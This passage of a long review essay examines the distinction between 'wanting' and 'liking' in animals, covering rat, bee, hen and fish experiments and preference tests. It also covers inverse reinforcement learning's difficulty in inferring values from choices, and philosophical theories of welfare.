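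Repetitive behaviour is harder to interpret. Some sows in narrow stalls bite the bars, some zoo carnivores pace the same route for hours, and some stabled horses grip a door with their teeth and repeatedly pull back. Robinson and Berridge suggest that dopamine can make actions attractive as well as objects, and stimulant drugs that raise dopamine can produce repetitive movements in animals. So a horse might "want" to grip the door without enjoying it. But it might equally be acting out of habit or soothing itself, so the divergence is again only inferred. Even a good measure of "liking" would be hard to apply, because nobody knows exactly what reward the horse is getting, or when.

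Foods that people have made unusually attractive should be easier to study. Manufacturers add fats and flavourings to make pet food more appetising, and many dogs keep eating long after they have had enough. Robinson and Berridge describe an extreme human parallel in people born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness. These people crave food constantly despite being obese, and their brains react strongly to food cues just after a meal.

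That shows "wanting" persisting when the body doesn't need food, but the food may still taste delicious. Similarly, we can't tell from an overfed dog's appetite how much it enjoys each mouthful. To look for a divergence, researchers could feed animals a rich treat for several weeks and compare changes in how hard they work for it with changes in their taste reactions. If only the work increased, that would be a good example of incentive sensitization without drugs.

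### Bees, fish and other species

Sensitization occurs in primates as well as rodents. Robinson and Berridge cite a review that found overwhelming evidence of it in people and other primates after they took stimulants. The evidence from insects mostly concerns the pursuit of food. *CYP9Q1 Modulates Dopamine to Increase Sugar Responsiveness in Honeybees* reports that a honeybee's brain dopamine and its desire for food both rise when it is hungry and fall when it is full. *A lnc6100-Mediated ceRNA Network Regulates Dopamine-Dependent Food Wanting in Honeybees* defines "food wanting" as the internal state that drives an animal to seek and obtain food, which leaves open whether a bee enjoys eating it.

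Honeybees on farmland may also show misdirected "wanting". Neonicotinoid insecticides act on the same receptors as nicotine and can harm bees' memory and foraging. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking Honeybee Preference for Neonicotinoids by Interfering With Dopamine Signaling*, offered bees plain sugar water and sugar water containing the neonicotinoid thiamethoxam at concentrations similar to those in nectar and pollen. The bees took more of the contaminated food from the first day and continued to prefer it for ten days. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors reduced the preference.

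The bees did not seem to recognise the insecticide by smell, and earlier work suggests they can't taste it either. When Li and colleagues let individual bees choose between two feeders, the bees visited both equally often but stayed longer and took more sips at the contaminated one. Bees had more dopamine in their brains while eating the contaminated sugar than bees eating plain sugar did, but the difference was gone ten minutes later.

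The role of dopamine makes "wanting" a reasonable explanation. But the longer feeding could also point to "liking", as longer bursts of licking may do in rats. Even if the bee can't taste the insecticide, it might make the meal more rewarding once the bee starts eating. A preference for something harmful therefore doesn't by itself show that bees want it without liking it. The concentrations in these choice tests also had no significant effect on survival over ten days, so the bees were not choosing a food that detectably shortened their lives in that time.

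Fish present a similar problem. Heck and colleagues trace behaviour triggered by cues from single-celled organisms to humans, so fish probably show it too. An aquarium fish that rushes to the surface when its owner lifts the lid has evidently learned a cue for food, but its rush does not show how much it likes the food. Its response after tasting the food may be more informative, since fish often spit pellets out. Researchers could compare how quickly a fish approaches different pellets with how often it spits them out. They would also need to vary its hunger, because a hungry fish might swallow a pellet it does not like.

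## Which of the two do preference tests and learning from behaviour pick up?

Animal welfare scientists can rarely film an animal's mouth and score the footage frame by frame, so they usually watch what the animal approaches, chooses or works for. Dawkins (2023), in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, recommends these methods for finding out what farm animals value, but she doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking". An AI could learn from the same data, but each method mixes wanting and liking with learning in a different way.

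### What each test measures

The simplest method is to let the animal choose. In one experiment, researchers led dairy cows after milking to a spot 48 metres from both a pasture and indoor housing with high-energy food. The cows chose the pasture 66 per cent of the time. They could then move freely between the two until the next milking, and overall they spent more time indoors, although this varied with the weather, the season and the time of day. The choice after milking shows which place attracted a cow more at that moment, given what she had learned about both, but not which she enjoyed more once she was there. The time she spent in each place doesn't show that either, because she may have gone inside for the food.

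Dawkins thinks the best evidence comes from making animals work. Even bacteria move towards some chemicals, but an animal that learns an arbitrary action to get a reward, and switches to the opposite action when the rule changes, must have the reward as its goal. Experimenters can then make the action harder. Cows push open heavy gates to reach a rotating brush, moving as much weight as they do for food after an hour and a half without eating. This is strong evidence that they are motivated to use the brush, but weaker evidence of how much they enjoy it, since amphetamine made rats work harder for sugar without increasing their "liking" reactions.

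Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Processing under Chronic Pain from the Perspective of "Liking" and "Wanting"*, class working for a reward as a measure of "wanting". In one experiment they review, mice with chronic pain gave up sooner when each food pellet required more nose pokes than the last. The same mice worked as much as before when the number of pokes stayed fixed, and their preference for sugar water did not change. So a test that requires the same small effort for every reward can miss a loss of motivation.

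Liu and colleagues class the preference for sugar water, measured by comparing how much sugar water and plain water an animal drinks, as a measure of "liking". Yet they also list daily food and water intake among the measures of "wanting", and it is hard to see why drinking counts as "liking" in one case and "wanting" in the other. An opioid drug in one part of the accumbens made rats eat more while reducing their "liking" reactions, so intake by itself is a poor guide to "liking". Liu and colleagues also call the sugar test unstable because its results can change with the experimental conditions and the type of animal.

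How fast an animal approaches something becomes more informative as the animal gains experience. Dawkins describes an experiment in which sheep ran down a corridor. At the far end, handlers caught some of the sheep, caught others and immobilised them with an electric current, and left the rest alone. On later runs, the sheep left alone ran fastest. The electrically immobilised sheep ran more and more slowly, and eventually became reluctant to approach the end at all. They slowed down because of what had happened to them, so their speed is indirect evidence of how unpleasant it was. But speed also depends on motivation at the time. For example, mice with extra dopamine set off sooner for a sweet reward that they "liked" no more than other mice did.

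Some researchers look at how excited an animal gets before a reward. *A concept of welfare based on reward evaluating mechanisms in the brain* (2001) proposes this anticipatory behaviour as an indicator of the state of an animal's reward systems. *Anticipatory Behavior for a Mealworm Reward in Laying Hens* (Taylor, Hamlin and Crowley, 2020) cites experiments in which rats became more active when a signal announced an enriched cage or sexual contact, but not when it announced a barren cage. Because the reward has not arrived, this behaviour reflects "wanting" and learning much more than "liking". It is also hard to use as a sign of good welfare, because rats in barren cages anticipate rewards more than rats in enriched cages do, while chronically stressed animals often stop anticipating them.

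In conditioned place preference, experimenters give an animal an experience in one distinctive place and usually nothing in another, then see where it spends its time. One pairing can be enough, so Dawkins recommends the method for events that happen only once, such as a medical procedure. If the animal starts to favour the place, she takes this as a sign that it liked the experience. But the experience is over before the test, so it can affect the choice only through what the animal has learned. A learned cue can also attract an animal even if the cue was never linked to pleasure. Some of the rats that kept touching the shock rod later preferred a smell associated with it.

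A judgement bias test measures an animal's general mood and expectations, not how much it likes a particular reward. Researchers teach the animal that one tone means food and another means something unpleasant, such as a burst of noise, and then play a tone in between. An animal that approaches seems to expect the good outcome, and animals kept in poor conditions tend to approach less. However, an animal might also approach because it "wants" food more strongly, without being any more confident of getting it.

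| Test | What it mainly tracks | How "liking" can affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | "Wanting" and learning | Through earlier experience of the options |
| Work for access | "Wanting" | Through earlier experience of the reward |
| Approach speed | "Wanting" and learning | Through changes in speed after the first experience |
| Anticipatory behaviour | "Wanting" and learning | Only through memory, as the reward has not arrived |
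| Sucrose intake | "Wanting" and "liking" | Directly, while the animal drinks |
| Conditioned place preference | Learning and the attraction of a cue | Through memory of the experience |
| Judgement bias | Mood and expectations | Only indirectly, and not for a particular reward |

An animal's reactions during an experience should be closer to "liking". Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, report that rats call at around 50 kilohertz during play and at 22 kilohertz after a foot shock. When people play with rats, the colour and angle of the rats' ears also change. Mice have no known calls that clearly separate good states from bad ones. Rodents in pain often build poorer nests and burrow less, but nobody knows whether either behaviour differs between mice that feel good and mice that feel neither good nor bad.

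### Can a drug separate the two in hens?

Taylor and colleagues gave hens nalmefene, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, to try to remove the pleasure of a treat. If opioids are needed for "liking", a hen on nalmefene should approach an unfamiliar treat as readily as other hens the first time. Unlike the others, she should not become keener on it over the following days, because she would not have enjoyed it.

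They used 80 hens and gave them injections of either nalmefene or salt water, once or twice a day for four days. Half an hour after the morning injection, they placed a closed transparent box containing five live mealworms at the front of each hen's cage. She could see the mealworms and peck at the box for about two minutes before the experimenters opened the lid. These are the shares of hens that pecked the closed box:

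| Injection | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water, once a day | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| Salt water, twice a day | 40% | 89% | 100% |
| Nalmefene, once a day | 12.5% | 12.5% | 22% |
| Nalmefene, twice a day | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The hens on salt water became keener but those on nalmefene did not, much as Taylor and colleagues had predicted. By the fourth day, the two salt-water groups took an average of 7 and 29 seconds to peck the box, compared with 96 and 112 seconds for the nalmefene groups.

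The first day's results are a problem for their explanation. The shares did not differ statistically significantly that day, but the hens on nalmefene already took longer to peck the closed box, about 108 seconds compared with 95. None of the hens had eaten the mealworms yet, so a lack of pleasure from eating them can't explain the delay. The drug probably reduced the hens' motivation or curiosity directly. It was also active during the later tests, so those results could have the same cause.

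Hens given nalmefene twice a day ate an average of 83 grams of standard feed over the trial, while the other groups ate between 218 and 281 grams. Taylor and colleagues also argue that the drug left the hens' ordinary appetite intact, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But the percentages and statistics suggest that the mealworm results come from only about ten hens per group, and with groups that small, a large difference in appetite could easily fail to reach significance.

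Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the drug may have affected motivation or learning, and suggest testing hens on later days without it. A hen that had eaten mealworms without enjoying them should still show little interest once the drug has worn off. The experimenters would need to wait long enough for that to happen. Among hens injected twice a day, none that received nalmefene touched an unfamiliar ball two days after the last injections, compared with half of those that received salt water.

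Another option is to give nalmefene to hens that already love mealworms. If the drug affects only "liking", the hens should run to the box as eagerly as usual the first time they are on it, and lose interest only after eating the mealworms.

### Does approach mean that an animal feels good?

Gygax (2017), in *Wanting, liking and welfare*, proposes a model of how vertebrates decide what to do. An animal values its options largely by the rewards and punishments it can expect from them. Wanting then drives it to act, and it likes or dislikes the outcome, which affects what it does next. Gygax argues that, because of this feedback, reaching goals matters more for an animal's welfare than avoiding unpleasant things.

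In this model, disliking an outcome should eventually reduce an animal's motivation to pursue it. This probably usually happens, but the rats kept approaching the shock rod for as long as the laser was working. Someone who records only what an animal pursues can't tell whether this feedback is working. Gygax recommends studying "wanting" and "liking" in circumstances that resemble the animal's natural life, which would at least show how often the feedback fails there.

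Many researchers treat approach as a sign that an animal is in a good state and avoidance as a sign of a bad one. Judgement bias tests rely on this assumption. But some animals approach predators to inspect them, and many have to enter dangerous places to feed. Such an animal may weigh expected pleasure against fear and approach only if the pleasure is greater. Some experiments on feeding under threat fit that account, but in many others the animals did not make the best trade-off, and some took or avoided risks regardless of their energy reserves. Risk-taking also tends to go with anxiety and aggression, which don't suggest that an animal feels good.

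The usual scheme describes an animal's state by how good or bad it feels and how aroused it is. Adding how much control the animal feels it has could improve the scheme. An animal that feels able to cope with a threat might approach it while still finding it unpleasant. This could explain some risky behaviour, but researchers would need to measure the feeling of control separately, because otherwise they could use it to explain any approach that didn't fit the scheme.

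### How a program infers values from choices

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives a program a reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes or actions, and the program learns to behave in ways that earn a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes how a person or animal behaves and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a full account of the behaviour, and more useful in new environments.

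Nobody behaves perfectly consistently, so a common method assumes that an agent usually chooses the better option and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The odds of choosing one option over another then rise exponentially with the difference in value:

odds of choosing A over B = e^(β × (value of A − value of B))

Here e is about 2.72, and β is a number that measures how reliably the agent chooses what it values more. If β is 0, it chooses at random. Taking natural logarithms gives the difference in value from the choices:

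value of A − value of B = ln(odds of choosing A over B) ÷ β

β can't be inferred from the choices alone, so the calculations below set it to 1. If the true β is positive, this only fixes the unit in which value is measured.

### Sugar, cocaine and a laser

In the 2020 paper with the first shock-rod experiment, Warlow and colleagues also tested a choice between two ordinary rewards. They trained rats to poke their noses into one hole for a sugar pellet and another for an intravenous dose of cocaine. The laser stimulated the central amygdala in five rats whenever they earned sugar, and in six others whenever they earned cocaine. Another five rats were controls, as in the shock-rod experiment.

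Each session began with two doses of cocaine and two sugar pellets, so every rat had recently taken both. Each rat could then make up to ten choices, ten minutes apart. By the fourth day, the stimulated rats were choosing whichever reward came with the laser 87 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the controls.

For the rats whose laser came with sugar, the odds of choosing sugar were 0.87 ÷ 0.13, or about 6.7. The natural logarithm of 6.7 is 1.9, so a program using the formula would calculate that sugar was worth 1.9 more than cocaine. For the rats whose laser came with cocaine, it would calculate that cocaine was worth 1.9 more than sugar, even though the pellets and the drug were the same in both groups. The controls' choices give a difference of −0.04, which is practically zero.

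These figures are rough. The 87 per cent has a standard error of four percentage points, which corresponds to a value gap of about 1.6 to 2.3. The controls' figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 13 points.

A more careful program might give the laser a value of its own. Sugar and cocaine would then be worth about the same, and the laser would add 1.9 to either. But if the laser were worth 1.9 by itself, rats should also choose it over nothing by about 6.7 to 1. In the empty-spout test that the shock-rod rats also took, only 3 of 10 rats touched the laser spout more than 50 times in a session and at least twice as often as the other spout. The program would therefore have to give the laser a high value with sugar or cocaine and a low value without them. That would predict the choices well enough, but not explain why the laser made such a difference.

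The stimulated rats' other behaviour matched their choices. When only one hole was available, they took about 3 seconds to poke their noses into it if it was the laser hole and 97 seconds if it was the other. They kept poking into the laser hole during pauses when this earned them nothing, and they nibbled and bit it twice as much as the other hole. But these are all measures of pursuit, so checking the choices against them would not have revealed a problem if the laser had increased only "wanting".

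Warlow and colleagues did not measure "liking" in this experiment. They cite an earlier finding that such stimulation does not increase "liking" reactions to sugar, so "wanting" is the more likely explanation for the sugar group. Nobody has comparable evidence for the cocaine group.

*Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems* describes a simpler comparison, in which rats chose between cocaine with the laser and the same cocaine without it. The laser stimulated only CRF neurons. By the end of testing, the rats preferred the cocaine with the laser by 4 to 1. The formula converts that ratio into a value gap of 1.4 between two identical doses. Most of these rats also worked a little for the laser alone, so some of the gap may reflect the laser's own appeal.

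Stimulation doesn't always override the preferences an animal already has. Fraser and colleagues offered rats pairs of drinks chosen from alcohol, sugar water and bitter alcohol, and stimulated the central amygdala whenever they licked from one of the two bottles. This biased the rats' choices, but the effect depended on which drinks they already preferred. The laser therefore doesn't produce the same value gap of 1.9 with every option it is paired with.

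### Why more observation would not be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a program could learn from an exact description of what an agent would do in every situation. They describe the agent as a reward function, which represents its values, combined with a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The program has to work out both parts from the behaviour alone.

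They prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, because for any behaviour, there is a possible planner that would produce it whatever the agent's reward function.

Their proof covers agents that always do the same thing in the same situation, but the same ambiguity affects the rats' choices. Suppose that the laser can pull a rat towards sugar independently of how much the rat values it:

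log odds of choosing sugar = β × (value of sugar − value of cocaine) + laser's pull

All four of these invented rats would choose sugar 87 per cent of the time:

| Description of the rat | Value of sugar minus value of cocaine | β | Laser's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values sugar more and usually chooses what it values | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Values both equally, but the laser pulls it towards sugar | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
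| Values cocaine more, but the laser's pull is stronger | −1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Values cocaine more and usually chooses what it values less | −1.9 | −1 | 0 |

Switching off the laser would show whether it caused the choices, but not whether it had changed what the rat valued or made the rat act against its values.

Telling the program to prefer the simplest explanation would not rule out explanations that seem absurd, like the last rat in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the planner. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the agent values nothing and just behaves as it does. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar length in which the values are reversed and the agent pursues what it values least. This part of the argument is less rigorous than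 the theorem, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that favours the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable language.

The mistake could be bad for whoever the AI is trying to help. The AI's regret is how much worse its outcome is, judged by the agent's true values, than the best outcome it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI does, some possible set of values would make its regret at least half as large as the worst possible. The AI can't rule out that set by watching the agent, because the agent's behaviour fits every set of values.

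They conclude that the program needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the agent's values or planner that nobody can derive from observation. The formula for choices already assumes that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rare, so it gives wrong answers when an agent repeatedly makes the same mistake. Some researchers have programs infer a person's values while also looking for particular human biases, such as giving too little weight to later rewards. A similar program for animals could look for excessive "wanting".

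Another idea is to treat apparent mistakes as good decisions in the environment where the agent's ancestors lived. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they do not. The idea would not help much with animals either. As Dawkins points out, wild carnivores have to eat quickly before competitors arrive, which helps to explain why dogs gulp down their food and overeat. But we can't infer from this how much a dog values the last few mouthfuls.

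Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful about inferring people's preferences, because people often agree on which of one another's actions are irrational and so must already share some normative assumptions. It is less clear that people would agree on which of a rat's actions are irrational.

### Could "liking" data supply the missing assumption?

"Liking" reactions are behaviour too. Adding them to the record gives the program more data to fit, but the theorem still applies. Suppose that Warlow and colleagues had put sugar water into the rats' mouths and found the same number of "liking" reactions with the laser on as with it off. Many people would conclude that sugar was worth the same either way, and that the laser had only pulled the rats towards it. That conclusion assumes that an animal values a reward more when it "likes" it more. The assumption can't come from the data, but a designer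 who makes it can use the reactions to infer how much the animal values the reward.

Researchers could first record how ordinary rats react to sugar solutions of different strengths and which solutions they choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten extra "liking" reactions to a solution normally go with an increase of 0.5 in the log odds of choosing it. If a laser raised the log odds by 1.9 without producing any extra reactions, "liking" could explain none of the increase. If the laser also produced ten extra reactions, "liking" could explain 0.5 of the increase but not the other 1.4.

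A habit or a false expectation could also make a rat choose something more often than its reactions would predict, so the excess would not necessarily be "wanting". The method also makes another normative assumption, that ordinary rats' choices are a fair guide to what they value. It would work only for rewards that produce reactions someone can score, such as the sugar in Warlow and colleagues' experiment but not the cocaine.

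## Which of the two makes an animal's life go better?

A designer who treats a rat's "liking" reactions as evidence of what it values assumes that liking matters to how well the rat's life goes. Philosophers have long disagreed about this. Some think how well a life goes depends on getting what one wants, others think it depends only on pleasure and pain, and others think it depends on both. They usually have people in mind, but their theories also lead to conflicting conclusions about two of the rats described earlier.

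The first rat keeps going back to an electrified rod while a laser stimulates its central amygdala. The second has lost most of its dopamine. It licks at sugar water put into its mouth but does nothing to get more.

The dispute is about what is good for an animal in itself. Under any theory, food can be good for the second rat because it keeps the rat alive, and a shock can be bad for the first if it causes an injury. The theories differ on whether reaching the rod or tasting the sugar makes a rat's life better apart from such effects.

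### Getting what one wants

The simplest desire theory holds that getting what you want is good for you, and that nothing else is good for you in itself. Fanciullo sets out the usual version in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare* before arguing against it. In this version, the thing you want has to happen, but you don't have to know about it. If you want your team to win and it wins while you are asleep, your life has gone slightly better.

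Several philosophers add that getting what you are averse to is bad for you. An aversion is more than a desire for the opposite. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies, 2025) illustrates this with two violinists who play at a party. One expects the guests to ignore her and would be thrilled if they listened. The other takes their attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Both would rather have the guests' attention, but getting it would be very good for the first violinist and do little for the second. Being ignored would be bad mainly for the second.

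The rat at the rod gets both something it wants and something it is averse to. Under the theory, whether its life has gone better overall depends on which of the two is stronger. If the stronger desire is the one the animal acts on when it has to choose, then the attraction was stronger each time the rat returned to the rod, and each return made its life better.

A desire theorist could reply that the rat never chose the shocks. It may have wanted to investigate the rod without getting hurt, and sometimes it seemed to hold back its paw. This makes the verdict less absurd, but reaching the rod is still a benefit under the theory. A control rat that stayed at the other end of the chamber, with no desire to go near the rod, would have missed that benefit. It is hard to believe the control rat was worse off in this respect.

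The simple theory also seems wrong about the second rat. It implies that the taste of sugar does not make that rat's life better, however much the rat enjoys it, because the rat does not want sugar.

The best reason to hold this theory is that it ties an individual's good to the individual's own point of view. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, cites the philosopher Peter Railton, who argues that what is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive. If a theory said something could be good for you even though it didn't appeal to you at all, it would be describing someone else's idea of your good. Economists have another reason to define welfare by what people choose, since choices are easy to observe. Heathwood replies that a theory isn't more likely to be true because it makes welfare easier to measure.

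Cases involving people also count against the simple theory. Derek Parfit imagined being injected with a drug that makes you wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire becomes painful only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, the drug gives no pleasure, and you always have plenty of it. You would satisfy a strong desire every day, but it isn't plausible that whoever addicted you did you a favour. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees, for no reason. Turning on radios doesn't seem to do him any good.

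### Counting only what attracts

Heathwood answers by keeping the desire theory but excluding desires like these. He thinks the word "desire" has two senses, and illustrates them with an example from Justin Gosling. A man who has been working all morning longs to go for a walk in the country, but goes to comfort a depressed acquaintance instead. He must have wanted to make the visit in one sense, because he chose it freely, but in another sense he didn't want to at all.

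Heathwood calls the first sense behavioural desire, a disposition to act in ways that will bring something about. Its strength depends on what the individual would choose. The second, genuine attraction, involves finding a thing appealing, feeling at least some enthusiasm for it, and tending to view it "with pleasure or gusto". In Heathwood's view, only genuine attraction counts towards welfare.

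On this view, the man with the radios clearly gains nothing by turning them on, since he has no enthusiasm for it. The case of Parfit's addict is less clear, because Parfit doesn't say whether the drug appeals to the addict. If he merely feels compelled to take it, he gains nothing. If he is genuinely attracted to it, Heathwood accepts that he benefits, even if he wishes he weren't addicted. Heathwood thinks a drug that involved no harm, expense or worry would be more like a new food or hobby that someone had introduced the addict to.

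Some philosophers would disqualify a desire because the person disowns it or would lose it if better informed. Heathwood does not disqualify desires for either reason, so his theory does not require an animal to have opinions about its own desires. That makes it easier to apply to a rat than Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. But it also means he can't exclude the rat's attraction to the rod on the grounds that a laser caused it. He would have to show instead that the attraction isn't genuine.

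### Is "wanting" a genuine attraction?

Heathwood does not discuss incentive salience in the paper, but incentive salience makes rewards and cues attractive, so there is a good case that it satisfies his restriction. The man with the radios has only an odd disposition to turn knobs. The rats hovered over the rod, sniffed it, chewed it and climbed a barrier to get back to it, so they at least looked drawn to it.

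Heathwood describes a recovering heroin addict who has come to find the ritual of preparing and injecting the drug appealing in itself, because of its association with the high. He says that performing the ritual is a small benefit to the addict even if the drug then has no effect. A rat that gnaws a lever because the lever has appeared before food seems to have become attracted to it in a similar way.

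However, the word "attractive" may be misleading here. Heathwood means an attraction in which feeling is part of how the individual relates to the object. He warns that we could also call the man attracted to turning on radios, but only in a thin sense, much as electrons are attracted to protons. On Robinson and Berridge's interpretation, the cocaine users who pressed a button they called worthless had "wanting" without the feeling Heathwood describes, so they were not attracted to it in his sense.

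"Wanting" can therefore occur without genuine attraction, but the rat might still have felt its attraction to the rod. Heathwood suggests a way to tell whether attraction is genuine. If you are genuinely attracted to something and believe that you have it, you take pleasure in it. He offers this as a guide to the concept and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

By this test, if a rat was genuinely attracted to the rod and knew that it had it between its teeth, it should have been enjoying it. Nobody measured whether it enjoyed the rod. The closest evidence comes from the rats that ate avidly during electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus without showing any more "liking" for sweet tastes. They got what they "wanted" with no sign of extra pleasure, which suggests that the added "wanting" was not genuine attraction.

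A desire theorist might object that those rats stopped "wanting" each mouthful as soon as they tasted it. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, reports that Heathwood gives a similar reply in another case, where a woman spends years hoping to see an unusual sport again but no longer enjoys it when she does. Heathwood says that she is pleased at first, while she still wants to watch, and that by the time the pleasure has gone, so has the desire.

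Researchers could check this in rats by running sugar water into a rat's mouth and letting the rat press a lever to keep the flow going. If brain stimulation made the rat press more without increasing its "liking" reactions, the rat would be pursuing something it already had and didn't enjoy any more than before. On Heathwood's test, the extra pursuit would not be genuine attraction. If the "liking" reactions rose too, the case for calling it genuine attraction would be stronger, though the reactions can't establish that the rat feels pleasure.

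Evidence from people could help with the question of feeling. Researchers could ask the Parkinson's patients whose drugs gave them an urge to gamble whether gambling now appeals to them or whether they just feel pushed to do it. Railton describes desire as having two parts, a degree of positive attraction and a degree of striving. If the drugs increased the striving without making gambling more appealing, incentive salience would seem to be only the striving.

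But we can't decide by experiment whether to accept Heathwood's test. Someone could hold that a thing is genuinely attractive to an animal if it stands out and draws the animal in, whether or not it gives any pleasure. On that view, the rat benefits each time it reaches the rod. Heathwood's theory excludes the rat's "wanting" because it links attraction to pleasure, and without that link it is much closer to the simple theory.

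The rat without dopamine also gives Heathwood a reason to keep that link. The rat shows no attraction to sugar before tasting it, and Heathwood leaves open whether anyone can be genuinely attracted to something without being at all motivated to get it. But he says that eating a slice of pizza satisfies desires that form only in reaction to its taste. A rat with sugar in its mouth might be attracted to the taste in the same way, and so benefit from it. This attraction could not be incentive salience, which the rat seems to have lost.

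If genuine attraction is the same thing as incentive salience, then the first rat benefits from reaching the rod and the second doesn't benefit from sugar. To get more believable verdicts, Heathwood needs genuine attraction to be closer to "liking".

Heathwood might not mind, because he argued in an earlier paper, *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, which means wanting something while believing that you have it. He concluded that the best desire theory and the best pleasure theory are the same. But if a rat without incentive salience can still enjoy sugar, the desires in that account can't be incentive salience either.

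### What if only feelings count?

Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good for anyone in itself, and that only pain or other unpleasant feeling is bad in itself. On this view, reaching the rod is good for the first rat only if the rat enjoys it, and each shock is bad to the extent that it hurts. The sugar is good for the second rat if the rat feels pleasure when it licks, even though it would never have gone looking for sugar.

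To show that feelings matter, Fanciullo compares three lives that each last a single day. In one, a person stares at a wall and feels nothing. In another, the person feels constant delight, and in a third, constant disappointment. The second life seems better than the first, and the third seems worse. It would be odd to deny this for a rat that could feel the same things.

A desire theorist can agree, and say that disappointment is bad because we are averse to it. Fanciullo argues that this explanation never ends. When you feel disappointed, you know you are getting something you are averse to, and in his view this knowledge produces another unpleasant feeling, such as anxiety. The theorist then has to say that the anxiety is bad because we are averse to it too, which produces more anxiety, and so on. But in real life, disappointment about a pizza that never arrives doesn't set off an endless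 series of anxieties. It's simpler to say that the disappointment is bad because of how it feels.

The argument depends on the claim that getting something you are averse to, and knowing it, always produces a new feeling. Someone could deny this for aversions to feelings and say that the disappointment is the only unpleasantness. Fanciullo also says he hasn't shown that hedonism is true, since things other than feelings could matter too.

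The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you all the experiences of a rich and successful life while you accomplished nothing. Hedonism implies that plugging in would be just as good for you as living such a life, and most people find that hard to accept. The objection seems weaker for a rat. People want real friends and real achievements, but it is far from obvious that a rat cares whether a sweet taste comes from sugar or from a good imitation.

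### "Liking" that nobody feels

Hedonists have a different problem with rats, because they care about felt pleasure and taste reactivity measures "liking", which may or may not be felt. The volunteers who saw happy faces too briefly to notice them drank more without reporting a better mood. If "liking" can occur without any feeling, a rat could lick eagerly at sugar all day and be no better off by the hedonist's standard.

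A hedonist could avoid the problem by counting "liking" whether or not anyone feels it, but that would give up what made hedonism plausible. Fanciullo's day of delight seems better than a day at the wall because of how it feels to live through. If the delight consisted only of activity in hedonic hotspots, with no experience, it would be hard to say why the person should prefer that day. Pallies limits his theory to pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and says that if other kinds of pleasure exist, they aren't his concern.

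Tomasik (2014, *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*) thinks that consciousness comes in degrees, and that parts of a brain may be crudely conscious even when the whole animal is unaware of what they are doing. If so, one of those parts might feel the "liking" that a person fails to report.

He supports this with the example of midazolam, a sedative that stops people forming memories. In a survey of German doctors who used it during endoscopies, some said that patients moaned in pain and even screamed, yet most patients remembered nothing afterwards. So people may have felt something even if they don't report it later. But the example is only partial support, because a patient who screams is probably conscious of the pain at the time. The volunteers who saw the faces had not taken midazolam, so forgetting is a poor explanation of why their mood ratings stayed the same.

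Tomasik's proposal would also apply to "wanting". If one part of the brain can feel "liking" that the animal does not, another part could feel a craving that the animal does not notice. A hedonist who accepted the proposal would have to count those pleasures, and perhaps some miseries too.

A better response is to treat "liking" reactions as evidence of pleasure, not as pleasure itself. The hedonist can then say that the rat without dopamine probably benefits from the sugar, with a confidence that depends on how often "liking" and feeling occur together. Tomasik also doubts that we would care as much about "liking" without the learning and motivation that normally accompany it. This is a reason for caution about a decerebrate rat's licks, but it applies less to the rat without dopamine, which could still learn to find a taste disgusting.

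### Building desire out of feeling

Smithies and Pallies try to combine the appeal of desire theories with that of hedonism. Smithies holds that desiring something consists in feeling, or being disposed to feel, pleasure when you imagine it or displeasure when you imagine not having it. The stronger the feeling, the stronger the desire. Desires usually motivate us, but on his theory a creature can have either desire or motivation without the other.

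The rat without dopamine could therefore strongly desire sugar without ever acting on that desire. The rat at the rod would desire the rod only if the thought of reaching it was pleasant or the thought of being kept from it was unpleasant.

This seems promising, but it depends on what a rat can imagine. Smithies discusses the natural objection that his theory wrongly denies that animals have desires. A rat might picture sugar when it hears a tone it has learned to associate with sugar, and the salt experiment suggests that a cue can bring a taste to mind. But nobody knows whether the rat enjoys what it pictures. Most of the rats in that experiment did make positive mouth movements before they tasted the salt again, which is at least the right sort of evidence for desire under his theory.

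Pallies makes a claim about welfare without settling what desire is. In his hedonic subjectivism, your attitude towards something makes it good for you if you are disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for you if you are disposed to take displeasure in it. To take pleasure in something, you must have a pleasant experience that represents it. If a solar flare caused you to feel pleasure but you had no idea it was happening, you would not be taking pleasure in the flare.

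Pallies's theory differs from hedonism because it counts the object of a pleasure as good, as well as the pleasure itself. Suppose two rats enjoy a sweet taste, but one is eating sugar and the other is drinking water that a device in its brain makes taste sweet. According to hedonism, they are equally well off if they feel the same. On Pallies's theory, the first rat may be better off, because the sugar it enjoys is real. For people, this helps explain why life in an experience machine could be worse than a real life that feels the same. It matters less for rats, unless they can take pleasure in the sugar itself as well as the taste.

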